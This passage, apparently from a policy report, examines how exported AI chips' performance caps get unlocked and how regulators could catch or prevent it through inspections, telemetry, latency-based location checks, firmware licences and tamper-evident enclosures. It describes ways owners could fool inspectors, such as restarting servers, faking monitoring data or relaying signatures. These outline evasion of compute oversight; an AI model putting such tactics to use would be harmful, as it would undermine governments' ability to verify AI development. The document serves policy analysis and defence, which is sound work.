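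Makers of future chips could use a secure coprocessor with a published design, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, which anyone can search for flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026) used AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in this kind of firmware and circuitry. Nvidia's design is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not be certain which internal processor produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk names one and the company's patents name another. With an open design, an American regulator and a Chinese buyer could examine the same code and circuits, though they would still have to check that the manufactured chip matches the published design.

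## Checking chips after delivery: site inspections, telemetry and location checks

A laboratory can certify a chip's speed at export, but the owner may lift the cap later. Signed reports from the chip can reveal some changes, though probably not an unlock like the GeForce one, which leaves the approved firmware in place. To learn how fast delivered chips run, a regulator has to send people to test them or rely on data from the servers and buildings that house them.

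### What an unlock leaves behind

The table shows what remains of each kind of unlock once the owner has switched the chip off and on again.

| How the owner gained speed or memory | What remains after a restart | Where an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified driver (transfers between GeForce cards) | The driver file | The host computer's disk |
| Flaw in signed firmware (GeForce tensor cores) | Nothing on the card | Perhaps a program on the host that reapplies the unlock |
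| New fuse values (CMP 170HX) | The new values, with the extra SMs and memory | The fuses, or a count of active SMs |
| Fault injection at every start (Tegra X2) | Nothing in the chip | A small device attached to the board |
| Rebuilt board (RTX 5090 D v2) | The new board and memory chips | The board |
| Software that works around the cap (DeepSeek's H800s) | An intact cap | Nowhere on the chip |

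The GeForce unlock would be hard to catch because restarting a server removes it. An owner who hears that inspectors are at the gate could restart every server before they reach the hall, and could keep the program that reapplies the unlock, an ordinary file, on another machine. Changing fuse values or rebuilding boards takes far more labour per chip, and nobody can undo those changes quickly.

### Benchmarks on chips the inspector chooses

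The most direct check is for an inspector to arrive unannounced, pick some chips and measure their speed. The inspector should test each chip before anyone restarts it, because a restart would erase a temporary unlock. The inspector then restarts the chip, using a driver they brought, and tests it again. If the chip is slower the second time, its owner had probably lifted the cap temporarily. If it exceeds its certified speed both times, the unlock is probably permanent.

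An owner can defeat the first test by restarting the servers in time. But servers record how long they have been running, and an inspector who finds that a whole hall restarted ten minutes ago has reason to be suspicious. The owner could falsify these records, but would have to do so just as quickly.

The owner of permanently unlocked chips could instead slow them down for the visit, through the driver or by lowering the clock speed. Using the inspector's own driver removes a limit set in the owner's driver, but it might not remove one the owner has placed in the chip's protected settings. The inspector should therefore also compare the number of active SMs and the amount of memory with the maker's records.

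Checking a small random sample of chips is enough, because unlocking only a few gains the owner little. Suppose an unlock doubles a chip's speed. To raise a data centre's total computing power by 20 percent, the owner must unlock 20 percent of the chips. A random sample of 14 chips has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96 percent, of including at least one unlocked chip. For a gain of 5 percent, the inspector needs a sample of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

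Testing a sample of chips works only if the sample is drawn from all of the owner's chips. Otherwise, the owner could pass the inspection by keeping the unlocked chips in another building.

The inspector also needs permission to take servers out of service and run software on them, which customers with confidential data may resist. Getting into the building can be even harder. US officials cannot enter a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's agreement, and the operator would probably learn of the visit in advance. A chipmaker can include a right to inspect in its sales contracts and stop supplying buyers who refuse inspections, but that may not deter a buyer that already has enough chips.

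### Serial numbers and circuit boards

The inspector needs a complete list of the chips to draw a fair sample. Makers and distributors record the serial numbers of the chips they sell, and the inspector can compare these with the labels in the racks. If a number is missing, the owner has to explain where the chip went. Matching serial numbers does not show how fast the chips run.

Labels are easy to copy, and an owner with two sites could move the same chips from one to the other between visits. The inspector can use each chip's fused key to verify its identity instead of relying on the label, and can prevent double counting by sending teams to both sites on the same day.

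In one case, sales records helped to trace diverted servers, but only after someone had located them. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

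An inspector checking the labels can also look for physical changes. Extra memory chips or an unfamiliar board are easy to see on a gaming card once the cooler is off, especially next to a reference photograph from the maker. Some of the work on the CMP 170HX would also be visible, because Kate had to alter the board to get a faster link to the host. The fuse changes might leave only traces of solder on the board, since the owner can remove the fault-injection equipment afterwards. An inspector would need X-rays to examine the memory inside a data-centre chip's package.

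An owner can defeat a board inspection by keeping altered boards elsewhere. The inspection also requires shutting down and partly dismantling servers, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

### Power and network measurements

Measurements from outside the server need much less access. For example, a regulator can read a building's electricity meter without touching a chip, and the power it draws limits how much computing the building can do.

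The limit is a loose one. An H20 may draw up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700. If an H20 with its full tensor speed restored were as efficient as an H100, it could reach

989.5 × 400 / 700 = 565 TFLOPS

without exceeding its rated power. That is almost four times its capped speed of 148 TFLOPS. An inspector who checked only that the building stayed within the chips' rated power would miss the unlock.

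Comparing a chip's power use with its own earlier measurements would work better. If capped H20s drew well under 400 watts in a full-load test before export and later ran at 400 for weeks, the owner might have unlocked them. This requires a reliable baseline, but the US rule of January 2026 does not require the laboratory to confirm a chip's power consumption. The owner could also blame a new workload, or hide the extra demand by supplying it from a private generator.

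Power data is better for finding undeclared chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site declares 10,000 GPUs but uses enough power for 15,000, inspectors know to visit that site next.

An inspector could tell a large training run from many small jobs by measuring the traffic between servers, because chips that train one model together exchange results in a regular rhythm. The inspector would need access to the data centre's network equipment. An owner could disguise the rhythm with dummy traffic, with some loss of speed. The capped links on the A800 and H800 mostly carry data inside a server, where this measurement can't detect it.

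### How Nvidia checks its customers

Nvidia already visits data centres, mainly to find out who is using its chips. In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had tightened its checks on buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. According to Nair's Reuters article, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, Nvidia staff visit customers' data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, with oversight from the US Commerce Department. More than half of the previous customers failed the initial review and lost their authorisation to buy, though they can reapply. Reuters could not immediately verify the FT's report.

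These visits could include speed tests, since Nvidia's engineers know better than anyone what a capped chip should do. Nair mentions no such tests.

Regulators have good reason to doubt whether they should leave inspections to the chipmaker. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, on a list of firms it would not do business with. According to shipping records, Megaspeed still received more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips over the next eight months.

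On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expanded compliance programme. It said it would continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" to make sure products stay where they are allowed to be. It also created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board. It will require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

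### Software that reports to the maker

Nvidia presented this software in 2025 as an optional way for data-centre operators to keep their GPUs running efficiently. TechSpot thought that making it opt-in would limit its effect. By the end of November 2026, it covered more than 100,000 GPUs. China has roughly one million H20s, about ten times as many.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The data includes power use, temperature, errors, memory bandwidth and the reasons a chip is slowing itself down. The agent cannot change any settings. The service also compares drivers, firmware and configuration across the customer's GPUs. This could reveal a single altered chip, but if the owner alters all of them in the same way, they will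 still match.

Some of this data could help detect an unlock. A chip whose tensor cores suddenly do twice as much work will probably use more power or reach its power limit more often. Because the agent reports continuously, it could also record a temporary unlock that ended before an inspector arrived.

But the agent runs on a computer that the owner controls. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and a dishonest owner could write a version that sends false figures. The owner could also leave some servers out. The daily integrity check is much harder to fake because it uses measurements that the chip itself signs.

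That check, the strongest part of Nvidia's monitoring, works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. On Hopper chips, which include the H800 and H20, Fleet Intelligence collects the other data but cannot verify the chip's state. Fleet Intelligence does not support the A800's generation at all.

Fleet Intelligence also estimates a chip's approximate location from network data and system configuration, without GPS, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. An owner can manipulate both inputs, for instance by routing the server's internet traffic through another country.

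### How a location check works

A better method measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server, or landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

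or 100 kilometres for every millisecond. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there takes at least 38 milliseconds. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, it would take 25.

The owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip can seem further away than it is but not closer. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so the method can only narrow a chip's location to a region. It works well for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not for telling which side of a border it is on.

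Signing also takes time. If it takes 20 milliseconds, an honest chip next to the landmark responds no sooner than a chip 2,000 kilometres away that could sign instantly. The regulator can subtract the signing time, but only if it is sure the owner cannot shorten it.

The signature has to come from the chip itself. Otherwise the owner could have an ordinary computer in Malaysia respond in place of a GPU in Shanghai. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could still do this. An honest owner needs only a network connection and a chip that can sign.

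A location check doesn't measure how fast a chip runs. The country isn't in doubt for capped chips that Nvidia sold legally to Chinese companies, and a chip that someone has unlocked in its approved data centre will still pass. But inspectors have to find chips before they can benchmark them, and location checks can help. If 500 of a company's chips stop responding, or respond from a city where it has no declared data centre, inspectors know which chips to investigate.

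### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks of this kind. A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

By early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman who had to approve it did so on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

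The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help verify "whether the product has been illegally diverted" and can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not signed reports from chips) and location signals from the chip.

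The Commerce Department would choose among these options, which differ greatly in strength. A company's own statement is easy to provide but proves little. The text also allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the point is sound. It is even more important for performance caps, because an owner can remove a temporary unlock with a restart, while moving 1,000 chips requires trucks.

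The industry has disputed whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November partly supports Foster's account, since it describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The announcement does not establish whether the method would still work if a chip's owner tried to falsify the results.

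Even a well-enforced Chip Security Act would do little about performance caps. The committee's definition concerns diversion, and an owner who unlocks a chip at its approved address has not diverted it. The bill covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so it would probably not apply to the H20s already in China unless they changed hands. It would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, which could include protection against unlocking.

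### The back-door objection

Chip owners will worry about any system that lets a chip report to a foreign company or government. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's alleged "back-door" risks, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to access or control it. Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star.

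Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. In August, when some American commentators and policymakers were proposing remote "kill switches" for exported chips, it also argued against building back doors in, saying that hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

That is a strong argument against a switch that disables a chip, because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down thousands of GPUs at once. It is a weaker argument against a read-only reporting system, because an attacker who broke into one might learn where a company's GPUs are and how busy they are, but could not turn them off. Nvidia drew this distinction when it previewed its fleet software, emphasising that the service contains no hardware tracking, kill switch or back door, according to Converge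 Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*.

A Chinese buyer still has reasons for concern. Data on utilisation and power could show when a company is training a large model, and a US court or agency could order Nvidia to hand it over. The buyer can read the agent's source code but not the GPU's firmware. Nvidia's assurance in 2025 also depended partly on the service being optional, but a year later the company made it compulsory for some customers.

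A regulator could ease these worries by asking only for the chip's identity, its firmware version and the state of the protected settings. It doesn't need a record of the owner's workload to check a cap. An independent body could collect the data so that Nvidia would not receive it. The Chinese government could still forbid companies to take part, and the United States would then have to decide whether to keep selling them chips without the check.

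### From the chip to the data centre

In November 2026 the US government began regulating what data centres do with their chips after delivery. Chinese companies had been renting GPUs in other countries and using them over the internet. They never received a chip, and BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

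The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

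"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total can come from one data centre or from several that share work over a network. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a single data centre using these chips crosses the threshold at 758 of them.

A company could do a substantial amount of computing with 757 chips, because the threshold limits how much computing it can use at once but not for how long. DeepSeek's final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 757 chips, the same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months.

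The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner or operator must get a licence if the data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

To enforce this, inspectors need customer lists, ownership records and contracts more than benchmarks. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, so an exporter can no longer protect itself by not asking. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter must presume a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

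A customer could try to conceal its identity by using an intermediary, or divide its work among unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. The rule covers intermediaries, but an inspector still has to identify the customers using them. Power and network measurements can help because a large training run produces different readings from the many small jobs that a data centre might claim to be running.

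Performance caps still matter under this rule because it counts computing by TPP and covers only chips in BIS's existing entries for AI hardware. The H20's published figures put it just outside those entries, so 10,000 H20s would apparently add nothing to the total. If someone restored their full tensor speed, the same chips could have a combined TPP of up to 158 million, 13 times the threshold. BIS could avoid this undercount by counting each chip at the score its silicon could reach, but it would need to know each chip's hidden capacity.

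## A proposal to limit chips through firmware licences

Inspections and monitoring can reveal that an owner has lifted a cap, but by then the chip is already running faster. Offline licensing would build enforcement into the chip, so that it worked only while it held an unused licence signed by a regulator. The chip would not need an internet connection, because its owner could copy the licence to it as a file.

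CNAS and the RAND Corporation, another US think tank, both described the idea in January 2024. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie wanted to make stolen and smuggled chips useless, and to let regulators halt dangerous AI training by withholding licences. In return, regulators might allow chipmakers to sell to customers whom export rules exclude.

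### From application to expiry

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, along with details such as the chip's location and purpose. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file containing the identification number, a licence number and the amount of use allowed, and signs it with a private key.

2. The chipmaker passes the file on to the owner through its existing servers. It cannot write licences itself, because it does not have the regulator's key.

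3. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware, which then looks for a licence. The firmware checks the regulator's signature and the identification number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.

4. The firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down.

5. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. Without one, the chip does no more computing.

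The meter is lost when the power goes off, so an owner who restarts a chip forfeits the rest of its licence.

As an example, take a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H200, and a licence for 10²¹ operations. At full speed, the licence lasts

10²¹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days

If the chip averages 40 percent of its peak, the licence lasts 29 days. The owner gets the same total amount of computing however fast the chip runs. A cap at half speed would instead allow up to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day for the life of the chip, without further approval from the regulator.

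A quota on each chip does not prevent a large training run. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that threshold would take 10,000 of these licences, so a company with 10,000 chips could do it in a month with one licence per chip. To prevent this, the regulator has to consider the total number of licences each company receives.

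Petrie's design counts clock cycles instead of operations, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles per second. A chip that is waiting for data uses up the licence as fast as a busy one.

A licence that grants a quota of cycles limits the number of operations only if the chip's speed cap also holds. The GeForce unlock doubled the number of tensor operations per cycle, and an owner who did the same to a licensed chip could get up to twice as much computing from each licence.

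### What the chip needs

Petrie's design depends on three security features that many chips already have.

| Feature | What an owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Load altered firmware that leaves out the licence check |
| Rollback protection | Reinstall signed firmware from before the licence check existed |
| Secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power | Erase the record of used licences and use one repeatedly, or give many chips the same identification number and share one licence among them |

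An owner could save an early copy of the record of used licences and restore it later, so ordinary memory would not be a safe place to keep the record, even if it were signed. Petrie suggests using spare fuses instead, and guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would allow one licence every 18 days over five years, and every restart would use up another fuse.

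A chip without secure memory could instead generate a random number each time it starts and begin work only after the regulator has signed that number. This also prevents owners from reusing licences, but the regulator has to respond every time a chip restarts.

Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has all three features, though he could not tell how much secure memory is free. The brief describes the firmware stored on the card, but the driver supplies other firmware at every start. If that other firmware contained the licence check, rollback protection would have to cover it too.

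Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, so that licensing could be in use within a year. He thought the work would probably be simpler than building Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware would not have to recognise a workload. But he acknowledged that he lacked details of how the chips work inside.

The estimate includes chips already sold, but only if their owners install an update that restricts the chips. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. A company with smuggled chips has little to lose by not installing it.

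He also admitted that, without new hardware, physical attacks would remain possible, but he expected them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Kate's cheap attack on the CMP 170HX has since cast doubt on the need for expensive equipment, at least for older chips. His expectation that attacks would be hard to repeat at scale has held up better, since she had to work on each card separately.

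### Stopping a chip or slowing it

In Petrie's design, a chip without a licence stops working, while RAND's version, according to Ansari, would let it continue at 1 percent of its normal performance. An H200 slowed this much would have a TPP of about 158, and 100,000 of them together would be as fast as 1,000 unrestricted ones.

Slowing the chips does less harm than shutting them off if the regulator's licensing service fails, because customers can keep essential work going. But it also leaves a determined owner with more computing power. If the regulator wants to prevent large training runs, a cap of 1 percent of full speed is probably low enough, but at 20 percent a large company could compensate by using five times as many chips.

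*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that the restriction could also apply to a single function, such as memory transfers.

A chip that slows down when its licence expires has a performance cap that a small licence file can lift. A laboratory would therefore have to test the chip with a valid licence to find the highest speed its owner can reach.

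### How later authors use the idea

Petrie's main example was export control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licences in a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop the training of dangerously powerful models. The authority could approve renewals automatically in normal times, but would refuse them in an emergency or if someone moved a chip to a prohibited country.

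The more licences owners had saved, the longer such a pause would take to have an effect. Owners with a year's worth could run their chips for another year. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that the old ones have been used.

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish licences from compute caps, which stop a chip or a training run at a fixed total of computation. In the most ambitious version, a secure processor beside each chip would track all the computation that went into a model, even if many chips shared the work. They rate such caps as highly resistant to tampering but several years away, and firmware licences as easy to introduce but with low resistance to tampering. They take their estimate that licences could be ready within a year from Petrie's paper, so it does not independently support his.

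Ansari is more cautious in a taxonomy of April 2026, which classes hardware-enforced licensing as needing further research, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The H100 already has counters that could serve as a meter, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an attacker, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari also doubts that many countries would accept chips that a foreign authority can switch off.

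### Features that makers unlock for a fee

Intel has used a similar system in certain Xeon server processors. Intel On Demand let customers pay to activate parts of the chips, mainly circuits that speed up tasks such as data analysis. Customers could pay once or according to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

According to Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, activation begins when software stores a key certificate in the processor's non-volatile memory. The customer then supplies a token for a particular feature. The processor authenticates the token with the stored key and changes its configuration to switch the feature on. Each activation applies to a single processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*. Petrie's licences similarly each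 name a single chip.

According to Intel's documentation (2022), the system also had a meter, with one counter for the processor's total running time and others for individual features. The processor could send a signed report containing hashes of its licence record and meter record, similar to the evidence Petrie wants regulators to demand before they issue more licences.

Intel's On Demand shows that a maker can build such parts into a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence that they would withstand an attack, because its customers had less to gain from one. A customer who cheated Intel would have saved a fee for optional features and risked a dispute with an important supplier. Someone who defeated Petrie's licence check could use an entire AI chip that they were legally barred from using.

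RAND had pointed to Intel's On Demand as a commercially viable precedent, and Al Ramiah and colleagues also cited it. Intel archived the project's software on 10 November 2025, two months after their paper appeared, TechSpot reports. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand. Customers had complained about paying extra for circuits already in the processors they had bought. Buyers of AI chips would probably object even more to a licence that could stop the whole chip.

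### Who controls the keys

A licensed chip is designed to lift its cap when it receives a valid licence. Anyone who stole the regulator's private signing key could therefore write valid licences for every chip that accepts signatures made with it, without needing to find a flaw.

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them. Suppose three regulators each have a 1 percent chance of losing their key to a thief in a given year. If one signature is enough and only one regulator holds a key, the risk of forged licences is 1 percent. If any two of the three must sign, the risk is

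3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 percent. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which may be untrue if all three regulators buy the same equipment to store their keys.

The number of signatures required also determines who can stop the chips. If all three regulators must sign, any one of them can halt every chip by refusing, and accidentally destroying one key would have the same effect. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries or regions. It also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft exposes only one batch.

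The chipmaker has an even more powerful key, which signs firmware. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so someone with the chipmaker's private key could replace the regulator's public key with their own or remove the licence check. Petrie warns that someone could also persuade an employee to do this. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would not prevent it, because the altered firmware would not need their signatures. A chip could also require a regulator's signature on firmware, but if the code that checks signatures is read-only, makers would have to build this requirement into new chips.

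If someone steals the regulator's private key, the chipmaker can put a new public key in the next firmware update, but forged licences would still work on chips that had not installed it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests keeping the public key in memory that nobody can change. This prevents an owner from substituting another key, but the regulator could not replace the public key after a theft either, and the chip would accept forged licences for as long as it was in use.

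### What the 2026 firmware flaw means for licences

The GeForce unlocks exploited a flaw in firmware that Nvidia had signed. An owner might be able to use a similar flaw in a licensed chip to refill the meter or disable the halt, even with all the features that Petrie requires still working. The firmware would have a valid signature and could be the latest version, and the record of used licences would be intact.

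Licensing could even make such a flaw more likely, because trusted firmware has to read a licence file that the owner supplies. A mistake in the code that reads the file could let a specially written one take control of the chip before the firmware rejects its signature.

An owner who had disabled the halt could keep requesting licences as usual, so the regulator might not notice for a long time. It might discover the failure only when it withheld licences and the chips kept running.

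Petrie (2024) foresaw part of this problem, warning that owners could exploit one flawed firmware release indefinitely on chips that never received the correction. Petrie recommends testing each release thoroughly and raising the minimum firmware version whenever the maker fixes a flaw. The regulator could also refuse licences to chips with outdated firmware. That would push honest owners to update, but it would not affect an owner whose chips no longer need licences.

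The developer of the RTX 30 unlock considered Hopper chips outside the method's scope, so the flaw does not show that licensing would fail on the H100. A chipmaker could make a similar failure less likely by keeping the code that reads licences and controls the meter very small, and isolating it from other firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also recommends formal verification of the most critical parts, which means using mathematical proof to check that they behave as specified.

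Petrie also proposes having outside specialists attack the system and paying those who report flaws, preferably with the chipmakers' money. Governments could also relax export controls on chips in which nobody finds a serious flaw, which would give makers a commercial reason to invest in security. Pry, an independent researcher, found a flaw that led to unlocks for three generations of gaming cards, which suggests that outside testing could work.

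### Cheap mass circumvention or costly work on each chip

Petrie's priority is stopping attacks that owners can apply cheaply to thousands of chips. By this standard, a downloadable unlock like the GeForce one would be a serious failure of a licensing system, but an attack that took a technician two days per chip might be tolerable.

Ansari asks only that attacks by governments leave evidence. For companies and well-funded non-state groups, Ansari asks that breaking the system cost more than complying with it, which is closer to Petrie's standard.

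Comparing the cost of unlocking a chip with the cost of compliance makes sense for a company that could get a licence but would rather avoid the trouble. For a buyer who cannot get one at any price, the relevant comparison is with the chip's value. If unlocking required $2,400 of labour per chip, as in the slowest of Kate's unlocks, it would add about 9 percent to the $27,000 price of an H200, or $24 million for 10,000 chips.

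No such attack on the H200 is publicly known, and one might cost far more. But a government or a large company could afford it even at several times this price. The delay would help the regulator only if inspectors found altered chips in the meantime, and it would not help in an emergency if the owner had already unlocked the chips.

A regulator should therefore treat resistance to downloadable unlocks as the minimum, which the GeForce cards failed to meet, and use the cost per chip to judge how long the system would hold against a rich opponent.

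Petrie's 2025 paper appeared before the GeForce unlocks and does not discuss the kind of flaw that allowed them. Petrie concedes that firmware-based mechanisms "could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks targeting single points of failure". The GeForce flaw was also a single point of failure, but attackers could exploit it with software alone. For the next generation of chips, Petrie proposes moving the licence check from firmware into thousands of separate circuits.

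## Proposals to build limits into the circuit

Petrie's proposal for separate licence-checking circuits is one of several that would build a limit, or the protection around it, into hardware. Most would need new chips, because nobody can add circuits to a finished die. So far the proposals exist only as designs, simulations or partial prototypes.

### Fast links only within a fixed set

Researchers at RAND proposed a "Fixed Set" of chips. As Ansari describes it, each chip would have fast links only to preauthorised chips in the same group and slow links to all others. In 2023, BIS gave an example of such a set, with up to 256 chips and a limit of 1 GB/s across its boundary. The design is meant to stop a buyer from joining many sets together for a large training run.

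Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on many such sets, each holding a full copy. In every training step, each set processes different text and calculates a correction for every parameter. The sets then combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. At 16 bits each, the corrections take up 200 GB, and sending them at 1 GB/s takes each set at least 200 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips spend about 95 percent of their time waiting.

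The limit hardly affects running the finished model. A set that holds the whole model exchanges only text with the outside world, and even a million words per second would use less than 1 percent of the permitted rate. A company could also train a smaller model inside one set at full speed. But 256 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

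Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest enforcing such a limit with encryption. Each chip would encrypt the data it sends and give the key only to chips on an approved list, so other chips could receive the data but not read it. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power. This would be stronger than only reducing the links' speed, as on the A800, because an owner who restored the full speed would still need the keys to read the data.

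Ansari found in April 2026 that the restriction "does not yet exist", although NVLink already provides the fast connections inside a group. Ansari rates the on-chip version as speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness. He quotes RAND as saying more research is needed to keep such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal that includes selling chips in fixed sets, also warns that some of its mechanisms may need years of research.

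Training software may make a bandwidth limit less effective before anyone builds one. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, the 200-second exchange in the example would make the training run about 9 percent longer. It is unclear whether these methods can produce the most capable models. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop large training runs without hampering legitimate scientific computing.

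### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system, FlexHEG, to let rival governments check each other's AI development without revealing secrets. FlexHEG adds a "guarantee processor" to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering.

In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. A developer could use it to produce a signed statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above a limit. The rules could change only through an update signed by a specified group, such as several governments. Updates might be required every three months, and the processor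 would stop the chip if the owner didn't install one.

The enclosure protects the processor from the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between owners who want to cheat secretly and owners who would break an agreement openly. If the owner cheats secretly, the enclosure has to show signs of tampering that inspectors would find later. To stop an open violation, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the controls.

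A fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's walls could help detect a break-in. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a battery-powered circuit inside measures continuously. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. The voltage sensor matters because power has to enter from outside, and Kate's fault injection on the CMP 170HX mining card came through the power supply.

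When the sensors detect tampering, the system erases the chip's secret keys, so that it can no longer sign statements. It could also destroy the chip in one of several ways:
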